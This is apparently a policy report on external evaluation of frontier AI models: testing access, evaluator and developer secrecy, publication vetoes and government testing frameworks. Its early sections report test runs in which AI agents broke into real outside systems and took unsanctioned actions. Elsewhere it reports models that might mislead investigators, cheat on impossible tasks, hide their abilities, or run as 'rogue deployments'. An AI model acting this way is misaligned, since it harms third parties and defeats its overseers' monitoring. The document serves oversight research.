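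Other organisations soon found problems too. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The models had reached the internet through an environment belonging to Irregular, an outside testing firm. Anthropic had written in its instructions that there was no internet access, but there was, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had also attacked a real website from one of Irregular's environments.

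The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately allowed internet access in its test. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, some of them directed at real people. AISI found no resulting real-world harm and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. But the activity had started three days before the discovery, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran.

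These incidents give developers good reason to care how outsiders run dangerous tests. But they don't show that developers should run all such tests themselves. The largest incident happened during OpenAI's own testing, and Anthropic shared responsibility for the failures in Irregular's environment.

Anthropic first refused and then set conditions. It stopped all its cyber evaluations on July 23 and also paused outside ones on unreleased models. By the end of August, it had resumed both. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out what it now asks of anyone testing an unreleased model with reduced cyber safeguards:

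- The test runs in a sealed environment with no internet access by default, and the evaluator verifies this before each evaluation.
- The evaluator has the model look for ways out of the environment, under close supervision, before the real test begins.
- The evaluator confirms that each task is solvable in principle.
- The instructions state which systems the model may and may not touch.
- A monitor watches the model during the test and ends any run that goes out of bounds.

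A pause of a few weeks was justified while nobody knew how widespread the problem was, but an indefinite pause would not have been, because the conditions address the specific failures of July. The conditions may also improve the tests. According to METR, the creators of the test in the Hugging Face case estimate that 30–40% of its targets are impossible to exploit in the intended way, and an impossible task pushes agents to look for ways to cheat.

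Outsiders can check most of these precautions, for example by trying to reach the internet from inside the environment. Anthropic says it follows the same practices internally. A developer that skips a precaution in its own work has no good reason to demand it from an evaluator.

The main drawback of testing offline is that it is less realistic. The UK institute had allowed internet access because a human attacker would have it, so an offline test may understate what a model can do. The institute is now building finer controls on what its agents can reach. Anthropic will consider requests for internet access, but it decides them itself. If it refuses, the evaluator should report that the test ran offline and that the model might have scored higher with internet access.

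### Evaluators have secrets too

Bucknall and colleagues call the wider difficulty the mutual privacy problem. A privacy problem arises when an evaluator needs information that a model's developer wants to keep private. The problem is mutual when the developer also needs information that the evaluator wants to keep private.

| | Wants to keep private | Needs from the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Weights, activations, design, training methods and data, versions without safeguards | Assurance that the evaluator is secure and stays within agreed limits |
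| Evaluator | Test questions, methods, scoring rules | The exact version, a version without safeguards, internal workings, facts about training |

Evaluators need to keep their tests secret because a developer that sees a test can train a model for it, even by accident. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found strong evidence that test material had leaked into the training of about half of 31 models. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) warns that a developer could also deliberately train a model to hide its abilities on particular tasks, or to behave safely only on those tasks.

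Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Volkswagen scandal. Volkswagen's software recognised the official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and weakened the emission controls whenever the car was not being tested. An AI developer wouldn't need software to detect a test, because it usually knows when one is taking place and controls the model throughout.

Secrecy can make a test worse, though. After METR's predecessor audited an Anthropic model, Anthropic's staff wrote that they could have helped the auditor find more concerning behavior if they had known more about its approach. OpenAI likewise found the fault in the ARC-AGI-3 harness because it could see how the harness worked. An evaluator can often get this help by sharing its harness and practice questions while keeping the real questions secret.

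Developers also need to see less of an evaluation than it may seem. They need to know that the evaluator isn't misusing the model, which doesn't require reading the questions, but monitoring everything the evaluator does is the easiest way to find out. Developers have had little reason to look for another way, because evaluation is mostly voluntary and they can walk away if they dislike an evaluator's terms. Bucknall and colleagues conclude that developers' secrets are often well protected while evaluators get few guarantees. They warn that a badly written law could reverse the imbalance and leave models insecure.

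### Technical ways to protect both sides

| Method | Whose secrets it protects | Main cost | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero data retention | The evaluator's | Trust in the developer, fewer records after an incident | Available from some developers |
| On-site work | The developer's | Staff time, little privacy for the evaluator | In use, terms still changing |
| Secure enclaves | Both | Legal agreements and code review | Pilot on a small commercial model |
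| Cryptographic proofs | Mainly the developer's | Far slower computing | Research |

Zero data retention is the cheapest option, but Bucknall and colleagues are not sure an evaluator could ever verify that the developer is keeping its promise not to store the data. ARC Prize deals with this problem by testing models behind a developer's API on a "semi-private" set of puzzles and keeping its fully private set away from them.

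Deleting records also makes accidents harder to investigate. Anthropic found its July incidents by searching stored transcripts. When a developer stores nothing, the evaluator should keep the records itself and monitor the test as it runs.

**On-site work** suits evidence that a developer won't allow to leave its premises. For the Hugging Face investigation, two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They questioned nine researchers and read transcripts that included the raw chain of thought. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied a much fuller set, bringing the total to about 1,300.

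The investigators couldn't take data directly from OpenAI's systems or query the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts. Some of the attacking agents were copies of that same model, and METR could not rule out that it had misled the investigators. They still got far more evidence than an outside test would have produced, but OpenAI controlled their access to it.

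Embedding outside evaluators in AI companies is becoming more common. According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), frontier companies committed in September to giving outside evaluators employee-like access. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that asks for strong protection from company interference. But working on site does little to keep a test secret from the developer if the evaluator has to run it on the developer's machines.

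**Secure enclaves** could protect both sides at once. An enclave is a sealed environment on a chip that encrypts everything in its memory, so that even the owner of the computer can't read it. In outline, an evaluation inside one works like this:

1. The chip computes a fingerprint of the software it is running and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in.
2. The developer and the evaluator each check that the fingerprint matches the software they agreed on.
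3. The developer sends in the encrypted weights, and the evaluator sends in the encrypted questions.
4. The enclave runs the test, releases only the agreed results and shuts down.

The software that runs the model or scores the answers may itself be secret. Trask and colleagues let each side hide parts of its code, as long as those parts use only functions on an approved list, none of which can send data out.

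Early versions were expensive. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran a small, compressed version of Meta's Llama 3.1 in an enclave for $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost to run an uncompressed version on a graphics chip. Most of the difference came from using ordinary processors, which cost nearly 22 times as much as the graphics chip even without an enclave. The enclave then roughly doubled that cost.

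Graphics chips with built-in enclaves have removed much of that penalty. In November 2026, Trask and colleagues reported testing Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on private questions from the industry group MLCommons and from Singapore's AI safety institute. This is considerable progress from a 2024 trial, which used five test questions and GPT-2, a model from 2019. Trask and colleagues put the extra computing at under 5%, although this figure comes from an Nvidia blog post, not the pilot. Legal agreements and code review are now the main bottleneck.

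Privacy was still incomplete. Google could not easily remove all its proprietary code from the software that ran the model, so AVERI, the nonprofit running one of the tests, had to accept some code that nobody outside Google could inspect. Google also owned the cloud computers and ran the service that verified the enclave. An enclave is supposed to protect its users unless the cloud provider and the chip maker collude, but here the cloud provider was also the company AVERI was hiding its questions from. A test on another company's cloud would be more convincing.

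The pilot used Flash Lite, which fits on a single chip, and did not attempt the many-chip setup that the largest models need. The pilot also used fixed questions, which are much easier to contain than an agent that needs tools and a simulated network. For now, a developer can fairly say that an enclave isn't ready for a full evaluation of its flagship model, but it has less excuse for refusing to try an enclave on a smaller model with a fixed test set.

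**Cryptographic methods** would remove the need to trust a chip maker. With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer could prove that a particular model produced a particular answer without revealing the weights. Schnabl and colleagues describe such proofs as orders of magnitude slower than their own approach, which was already slow. The auditing schemes that Bucknall and colleagues reviewed also assumed that the developer could see the whole test. In 2025, they knew of no work that could prove to an evaluator that a developer wasn't logging the test questions.

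None of these methods can establish whether an alleged trade secret deserves protection. Bucknall and colleagues suggest a neutral intermediary that sees the whole evaluation and passes each side only what it needs. The intermediary could examine both the secret and the tool and decide whether the tool would expose the secret. This would need no new technology, but developers would have to give up some control, and both sides would have to trust the intermediary. Without an intermediary, an evaluator that doubts a trade secrecy claim has to take the developer's word for it.

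## Who controls what is published

An evaluator with good access and its own choice of tools may still need the developer's permission to share its findings. Three sets of terms from a single year show how much the developer's control over publication can vary.

| | OpenAI's contract excerpts, November 2025 | METR's four-company pilot, February–March 2026 | Anthropic's embedded METR team, October 2026 |
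|---|---|---|---|
| Must the developer approve publication? | Yes, in writing | No | No |
| What can it keep out? | Anything it does not approve | Any non-public information about itself | Information in narrow categories fixed in advance |
| Who decides what qualifies? | OpenAI | Each company, though METR could push back | Anthropic |
| What can the evaluator tell readers about removals? | No stated right | Whether they mattered to its conclusions | Whether it thinks they were justified |
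| How can the developer leave? | Not covered | Silently, until it approves the use of its information | By ending an arrangement it has announced |

### Written approval at OpenAI

The contract excerpts OpenAI has published let evaluators use their results for non-commercial research and publication, but evaluators must first submit everything to OpenAI for written approval. OpenAI describes this as a review for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the published clause doesn't limit approval to those two purposes. The excerpts also set no deadline for a reply, so OpenAI could hold a report until long after the launch it concerned without ever rejecting it.

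The definition of confidential information covers any model that OpenAI has not released, the model's outputs, and whatever the evaluator creates or discovers by using it. A model counts as unreleased if the public can't use that version on the date the evaluator proposes to publish. An evaluator who wants to issue a warning while it could still change the decision to launch therefore needs permission to disclose almost every result.

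Some versions of a model, such as helpful-only models and early snapshots, are never released and can stay "non-public" long after the finished product is on sale. Suppose an evaluator finds that the helpful-only version can guide a novice through growing a virus, and that the public version refuses to. After launch, this definition of confidential information no longer covers the refusals, but it still covers the finding about capability. OpenAI therefore keeps control for longer over results that depend on deeper access.

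Another excerpt, which refers to a "Researcher" rather than the first excerpt's "Supplier", is less restrictive. It lifts confidentiality for results from the publicly available version when they appear in non-commercial research, even without OpenAI's approval, but expressly excludes results from any other version. Most information stops being confidential after two years, by which time OpenAI will probably have replaced the model.

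The contract terms are confidential too, which could prevent an evaluator from explaining why its report contains little detail. OpenAI has been more open than its contract requires. It published the excerpts itself and allowed METR to tell readers about the approval requirement for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also points to reports by METR, Apollo and Irregular that were published after its review. These show that OpenAI approves some outside reports, but a blocked report would leave no public trace, so outsiders cannot tell how often it refuses.

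### Four companies and a silent way out

METR negotiated better publication terms for its 2026 pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public information it could disclose. METR then wrote a public report that none of them could block. It concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but it did not think they could make one highly robust against the companies' defences.

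Each company could still redact or anonymise non-public information about itself. To help readers judge the effect, METR put a redaction summary statement at the top of the report, in which it said that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to the conclusions. This is a weaker assurance than saying that nobody redacted anything. METR admits that the redactions removed some colourful details supporting its key claims without a note, and that deciding which redactions deserved one was subjective. The statement is therefore useful to readers who trust METR's judgment but can't reassure anyone who suspects it of being too lenient.

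METR refrained from contesting some redactions and from making some unflattering claims. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety.

METR says it stands by its conclusions, and any careful author drops claims that won't stand up. But METR describes doing this only with unflattering claims, and cutting only those makes a report more favorable even if each cut is defensible. Avoiding comparisons also withholds useful information. If one company's monitoring was much worse than the other three's, its customers and regulators would want to know which company it was, and an industry-wide finding puts little pressure on that company.

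### How silent exits distort the record

A company could leave the pilot until it approved the use of its non-public information. METR's private report came before that step, so the company could read its own assessment before deciding whether to stay.

Suppose a much larger pilot tests 100 developers, and 40 have a serious safety problem. After reading their private reports, 30 of those 40 leave. Six of the other 60 leave for unrelated reasons, such as a staff shortage. The public report then covers 64 developers, 10 of them with a serious problem. Readers see a rate of 16%, when the true rate among those tested was 40%, even if every sentence in the report is accurate.

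If the exits were public, readers could correct for much of this. They would know that 36 developers had left and would rightly be suspicious, because 83% of those developers had a serious problem. When exits are silent, readers can't tell the developers that left from those that never joined. Suppose 900 developers never joined, and the same 40% of them have serious problems. Then 390 of the 936 developers missing from the report have a serious problem, or about 42%. Learning that a developer is absent raises a reader's estimate of the chance that it has a serious problem by only two percentage points, even though the evaluator has 30 bad results on file.

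The actual pilot was probably less distorted than this. The four companies that stayed include several of the largest developers, and an industry-level report gave each of them less reason to withdraw over a bad result. But the option to exit silently can affect the work even if no company uses it. If one of four participants leaves, the evaluator loses a quarter of its company evidence and perhaps its next invitation, so it has a reason to soften its private report. METR says that its need for strong working relationships influenced its decision to offer silent exit.

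There is a decent argument for letting developers withdraw privately in a first attempt, since some might otherwise have refused to join. Making exits public would not fully prevent selection, because a developer that expected a bad result could decline the invitation. The argument is weaker for later rounds, such as the similar exercise METR tentatively plans for late 2026, because a company that has already taken part can hardly claim not to know what it is agreeing to.

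### Anthropic's October terms

In October 2026 Anthropic went further and gave up its veto over publication by the METR staff it had brought into its offices. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, describes three levels of evaluator in Anthropic's scheme:

- At level 1, the evaluator gets only what Anthropic thinks it needs for a narrow investigation and must have approval to publish.
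- At level 2, the evaluator sees more and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require it to remove information in certain categories, but the evaluator can say publicly whether it agrees with the removal.
- At level 3, the evaluator has access like an employee's, with the same publication rights as at level 2.

The six METR staff are at level 3. Anthropic's other partners are at an earlier stage, with less information and weaker publication rights, though Anthropic says it eventually wants several level 3 evaluators that each publish their own analysis. Under this scheme, Anthropic keeps its veto for evaluators at level 1.

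The METR team works under an enforceable contract and separately from the rest of METR, including colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. According to 春夏冬, Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material and information about the architecture of its models. Anthropic says it withholds architectural details because evaluators also work with its competitors, and it thinks a leak would be damaging and the details usually have little bearing on risk. Staff can share them with explicit internal approval if they are relevant.

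*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, by the Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026), gives the same three items as examples of what Anthropic can redact. Both accounts may be right, since someone working inside a company could come across withheld material by accident.

The weak point is that Anthropic has the final say on whether a passage belongs in one of the categories, as EconoTimes also reports. Because Anthropic has an interest in the outcome, it could interpret a narrow category broadly. Suppose METR found that a new model did part of its reasoning in a form that no monitor could read. That would be an important safety finding, but explaining it might reveal details of the model's architecture, and Anthropic could require METR to cut the explanation. METR could then tell readers that it had cut something important and disagreed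 with the decision, but it couldn't reveal what the passage contained.

Readers in that position would know there was a dispute but couldn't judge who was right. They would still be better off than under OpenAI's published terms, which give the evaluator no stated right to mention the dispute. A public complaint from an evaluator that Anthropic invited would also be embarrassing, which should discourage frivolous redactions. But the deterrent works only if METR is willing to complain, and it was reluctant to do so in the pilot.

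Anthropic has announced the arrangement and the size of the team, so it would find it hard to withdraw unnoticed. It could give the team less access without saying so, but METR keeps the right to state publicly what access it received.

### What METR has published since

METR published three reports on Anthropic in the three weeks after the announcement, but none of them cleanly tests the new terms.

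Jurkovic and colleagues wrote the first, dated October 20, under the older terms, which gave Anthropic a full veto that it did not use. According to 春夏冬, they agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, but thought this was mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training worked. They also doubted that the company's methods would reliably detect a high risk.

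These reviewers had read a private version of Anthropic's risk report, which described earlier episodes of worrying behavior and how the company's monitors had responded. They then rated two routes to sabotaging safety research as riskier, and the monitoring as weaker, than the public evidence suggested. They recommended that Anthropic publish four of the items it had removed from the public version.

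This review shows that a company with a veto may still allow criticism to be published. But it appeared five days after Anthropic promised to let evaluators publish freely, when blocking it would have been especially awkward, so it is weak evidence of how a company would normally use a veto.

METR disclosed that Anthropic could redact "any non-public information" from METR's two reports of November 5. These terms are much broader than the narrow categories announced in October. METR may have agreed to them earlier or under a separate contract. Either way, the two reports can't show how the October categories work in practice.

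METR could freely share the highest-level conclusions of its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence, saying it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but found some redactions difficult even to describe without revealing the confidential information.

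Even with the redactions, METR's findings led to an awkward headline for Anthropic. METR found that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, with substantial uncertainty. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted this finding with public calls for a slowdown by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

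METR also revealed that Anthropic's public and private statements differed. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's public August report acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. Privately, the company's central estimate was also just below two, and it suspected that even this was too high, but it conceded that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

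Anthropic's public wording was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2 and the company suspected that the true figure was lower. But it left out uncertainty that readers needed to know about. No redaction mark would have alerted them, because a company writing its own report can omit information without blacking anything out. Only someone who had read both versions could point out the difference, and Anthropic allowed METR to do so even though the private figures had not been published.

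The main finding is harder to assess. Brinsa describes it as the judgment of most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment, which suggests some were not persuaded. Without the redacted evidence, much of which METR found ambiguous, a reader can't tell whether the doubters had good reasons or whether the evidence was closely balanced.

### Parliament asks for the evidence

On November 27, Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic about the redactions and requested the full report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on December 4 in a letter, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White broadly accepts METR's conclusions but describes the omitted material as highly commercially sensitive. White also concedes that withholding the evidence "makes it hard for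 others to verify METR's work", and calls this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

The chair replied the same day in a letter with the same title, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026). Byrne acknowledged the case for keeping commercial secrets out of print but argued that Anthropic could still show them to a committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by December 11.

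Byrne's distinction is a good one. Anthropic says it worries that rivals would benefit, but a committee of legislators is not a rival, and the company has already shown the material to one outside organisation, METR. Anthropic might answer that METR's researchers signed a contract and have procedures for handling secrets, whereas a committee has more people, weaker controls and a political interest in disclosure. Those differences would be a reason to negotiate conditions, such as a supervised reading room, before refusing altogether.

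The exchange also shows how a right to disclose redactions can help. METR couldn't publish the missing evidence, but it could tell readers that the evidence existed and had mattered, so the committee knew what to ask for. If Anthropic had been able to make METR remove the redaction notice too, Byrne might have received a shorter report without knowing that most of the best evidence was missing.

### Whether this counts as oversight

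Under Amodei's September proposal, embedded evaluators would verify that a company followed its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trained them. He called this the key step in making promises to slow AI development verifiable.

Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at will, and argues that presenting METR as a meaningful check is suspicious enough to look like an attempt to evade oversight and to sabotage it more generally. Gyges is presumably worried that lawmakers will think someone is already providing that oversight.

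In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had not intended to claim to have audited anything or to provide meaningful oversight or accountability. It also said it had not designed the four-company pilot to provide robust accountability. METR and its critic therefore agree on much of this, and they disagree mainly about whether revocable access is worth having.

The case for giving outside reviewers internal access is that they can use evidence nobody else outside the company can get. In October 2025, METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report using internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, from 2026, drew on a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version of another report.

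According to 春夏冬, SecureBio received an unredacted report and 110 pages of supporting material for its review of Anthropic's biological and chemical risk assessment. Anthropic answered more than 70 further questions over two months. Anthropic kept the right to veto or redact the review, which broadly agreed with the company.

In its May 2026 review, METR noticed that Anthropic's summary of a staff survey had counted one missing answer as a negative one. It also criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions. When Anthropic planned changes to its report, METR wrote an updated review but published the original as well, and recommended that readers use the original. This was a sensible precaution, because the updated review alone might have left out criticism of problems that Anthropic had corrected.

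Gyges is still right that METR lacks authority. It can't order Anthropic to delay a release or hand over a document. Access is also most likely to end when it matters most, for instance if METR found a serious danger shortly before an important launch. Anthropic's cooperation in calmer months doesn't show what it would do then. METR's *Updates* reports about $71 million in commitments raised over six months, so METR could probably survive a break with Anthropic financially, but the money wouldn't restore its access to the evidence.

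The charge of sabotage is harder to support. Anthropic has said every frontier company should embed evaluators, and it aims to propose by December 15 how governments could support them, including their funding and independence. A company trying to fend off regulators would take a risk by inviting them to strengthen its evaluators, although it may propose something convenient for itself.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) raises a problem that would remain even if nobody could revoke METR's access. Auditors need claims they can check using agreed methods, but Cotra argues that AI companies don't make such structured claims about risk, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system would try to undermine human control. A good score on a company's alignment tests may only show that the model learned during training to do well on them. She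 concludes that the evidence has to be public, because standards can't develop if everyone relies on opaque judgments.

This applies closely to METR's November assessment. Its conclusion depends on expert judgment about ambiguous evidence, and other experts can't examine most of the best evidence or propose a better way to weigh it. An evaluator with employee-like access can learn more of what the company knows, but the rest of the field learns only what isn't redacted.

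### Terms at OpenAI and Google

After Amodei's proposal in September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that OpenAI would provide comparable access, according to a headline that 春夏冬 cites. OpenAI brought in its first embedded evaluators in November. The board committee that hears Transluce's complaints can help an evaluator get the evidence it needs, but sharing findings with the committee doesn't inform the public unless the evaluator can also publish them.

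A company that accepts good terms once can still refuse them later. OpenAI took part in the pilot, which gave it no right to approve METR's industry report, but a few months later it kept the right to approve METR's post on Sol. A developer has more reason to want control over a report on its own flagship model, because that report could hurt its business more than one covering four companies.

Google and Meta also accepted the pilot's terms, so neither can easily argue that it could never accept publication without its approval. Google summarised outside testers' findings on Gemini 2.5 Pro in its own technical report, which lets the company choose which findings readers see.

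Anthropic also mentions the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. As Anthropic describes the pledge, a company could keep it by hiring an evaluator and retaining the right to block everything the evaluator writes.

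## Testing agreements with governments

A government tester has some advantages over a private one. It doesn't need the developer's money, and it can employ people with security clearances who know how spies and weapons makers work. Legislators could also give it the right to test every model, which would end the developer's veto. So far, though, the American and British institutes have tested unreleased models because developers agreed to let them. In 2026 the White House also began to influence who could test a model and when.

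### The first agreements

Britain set up its AI Security Institute after hosting the world's first AI safety summit in 2023. The Biden administration created an American counterpart inside the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In August 2024, the American institute signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

Little is public about the terms. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress, quotes the central promise that NIST would receive access to "major new models" from each company before and after their public release. This leaves most of the important decisions open, including who picks the tests. The company can judge which models are major. "Access" could mean anything from a chat window to the model's internal workings, and a single day before launch would count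 as access before release. The Congressional Research Service also notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about testing, so the institute could find something alarming and tell only the company.

The agreements did not cover every frontier developer either, but coverage has improved. The Trump administration reorganized the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which announced expanded agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. That brought the total to five companies, not including Meta.

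In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) doubts that the center is independent of the industry. The center works through voluntary agreements, concentrates on national security risks and describes itself as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government. A body with that job has reason to stay on good terms with the companies, just as METR does. Hatheway gives no example of a finding that the center softened, and the center's tools for catching cheating models suggest that its technical staff take the work seriously. But the agreements don't require the center to publish anything, so outsiders would struggle to find a softened finding if there were one.

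### The framework nobody outside can read

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It directs the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the NSA, which spies on foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks, then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

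The order also calls for a voluntary framework through which developers can do three things:

- ask the government whether a model still in development is a covered model
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners"
- help the government choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure

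According to Tom's Hardware, an earlier draft allowed 90 days. Thirty calendar days contain 21 or 22 working days, just above the 20 that Charnock and colleagues suggest as a minimum for even black-box testing. But the order sets only an upper limit, so a developer that offered three days would still be within it. The period ends when trusted partners receive the model, which may be some time before the public does, so the government could test for longer if the developer allows it.

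The threshold depends only on hacking ability. A model that was excellent at virology but mediocre at hacking would not be covered, so the government would have to test it under the center's separate agreements.

Government access is also subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. Most of these protect real secrets. A veto over tools would fit most naturally in the requirement on use, which could forbid testers to send transcripts to a rival's grader or run probes on the model's activations. Whether it does depends on the framework, which the government had still not published in September.

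The White House finished the framework in time for its August 1 deadline (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Officials would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*), but they did invite AI companies to review it (SiliconANGLE, 2026, *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework*). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that by early September the largest companies had read the rules but most open-source developers had not. A coalition from the left and right was asking for the framework to be published, but CBS News reported on September 10 that it still had not been.

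The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The administration declined to produce key documents despite that agreement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office, sent the refusal in a letter.

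There is a good case for keeping the tests secret, because developers could train for them and hackers might learn from them. But without revealing any test questions, the government could publish how much time testers get, who chooses the tools and what a developer may refuse.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to catch. If the NSA's harness had a fault like the one OpenAI found in ARC-AGI-3's, the agency might decide that a dangerous model fell below the threshold, and few people would be able to correct it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. It suggests using federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as third-party assessors. These centers don't depend on money from the developers, but they work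 under contract to the Defense Department, which the NSA belongs to, so they would be better placed to catch technical errors than to resist government pressure.

### Washington asks to go first

In September 2026, the Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their latest models from Britain's institute until the US government had tested them. Koopman (2026), in *White House tells AI giants to hold models back*, quotes a senior official who said this had been American policy "with every new frontier model". The official said the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared models with allies.

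Anthropic appears to have complied with the request. It did not give the British institute access to Claude Mythos 5.1, and said that access was initially limited to US organisations. METR, an American organisation, did test the model. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the British. The institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, which is compatible with the request if the Americans had tested it first.

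The White House then changed its mind. American developers can again share models with the institute before release, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), a Reuters story about a report in the *Telegraph*. The administration and the two companies did not immediately respond to Reuters, so the public evidence is weaker for the reversal than for the original request.

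The American request had a sensible purpose. If a new model can break into government networks, officials will want to fix those networks before more people get access to it. But if the British waited for the Americans to use their full 30 days and then took 20 working days themselves, testing would take 58 days, almost twice as long as if both tests ran at the same time. A company that wants to launch next month would be tempted to skip the second test.

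The episode also shows that a refusal to share a model may not be the developer's own decision. The public learned that the British had not received Mythos 5.1 when the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged it. His admission didn't reveal whether Anthropic would have shared the model if the White House had not intervened. An outsider who knows only that a test didn't happen could easily blame the wrong party.

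### An accord with no tester

Days after the request became public, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a two-page document with four layers of control. The company monitors its models, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls, and an independent committee of the board receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

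*Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the accord asks AI labs to appoint an external auditor. This resembles the American system for auditing company accounts, but there the board committee has to appoint the auditor and set the fee. Neither account of the accord mentions a rule that would keep executives out of the choice.

The outside auditor's role is also limited to assessing whether the company's controls work, so a company could keep its promise without letting any outsider measure what its models can do. For example, an auditor might confirm that the company had run its own hacking tests on schedule but never run one itself.

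The accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The administration has not said how it will check whether the companies comply.

Still, six rival companies have publicly accepted that outsiders should assess their controls. According to the text, it may even make sense eventually to turn these measures into law. That will make it a little harder for any of the companies to argue later that outside auditors are unnecessary or impractical.

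### Whether a developer can refuse a test

None of these arrangements has published terms that guarantee the evaluator a particular test or tool.

| Arrangement | Could the developer refuse a particular test or tool? | Would anyone outside know? |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements with the US center, 2024 and 2026 | Probably, by withholding the model or the access the test needs | Not through any known duty to disclose |
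| Testing by the UK institute | Yes, in the same way | Only if the institute or the company revealed it |
| Voluntary access under the 2026 order | Yes, by staying out or possibly through conditions on use | No, unless someone chose to disclose it |
| The NSA's classified benchmark | Not once the NSA can use the model | No, the process is classified |
| White House Accord | Yes, because it prescribes no tests | Only if the company or its auditor revealed it |

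The NSA's benchmark comes closest to a test that developers cannot stop. Breaking Defense (2026) argues that there is "no opting-out" of it, because the order makes access voluntary but not the benchmarking. This is true of released models, since the NSA can buy access like any other customer and test them however it likes within the terms of service. But the order gives the agency no power to demand an unreleased model, and even asking whether a model in development is covered is part of the voluntary framework. A developer can therefore avoid the benchmark before release by not handing over the model.

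Developers may find it harder to refuse the White House in practice than on paper. The Congressional Research Service reports that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced hacking abilities. A company that has faced such an order will think carefully before turning down a "voluntary" request. Anthropic's apparent compliance over Mythos 5.1 suggests that an informal request can be enough, although the company may have had its own reasons to limit access. The British institute has much less power over American companies. When de Zoete acknowledged the missing model, he added that the institute had kept "strong relationships with all frontier AI developers", as one would expect, since it needs their permission to test future models.

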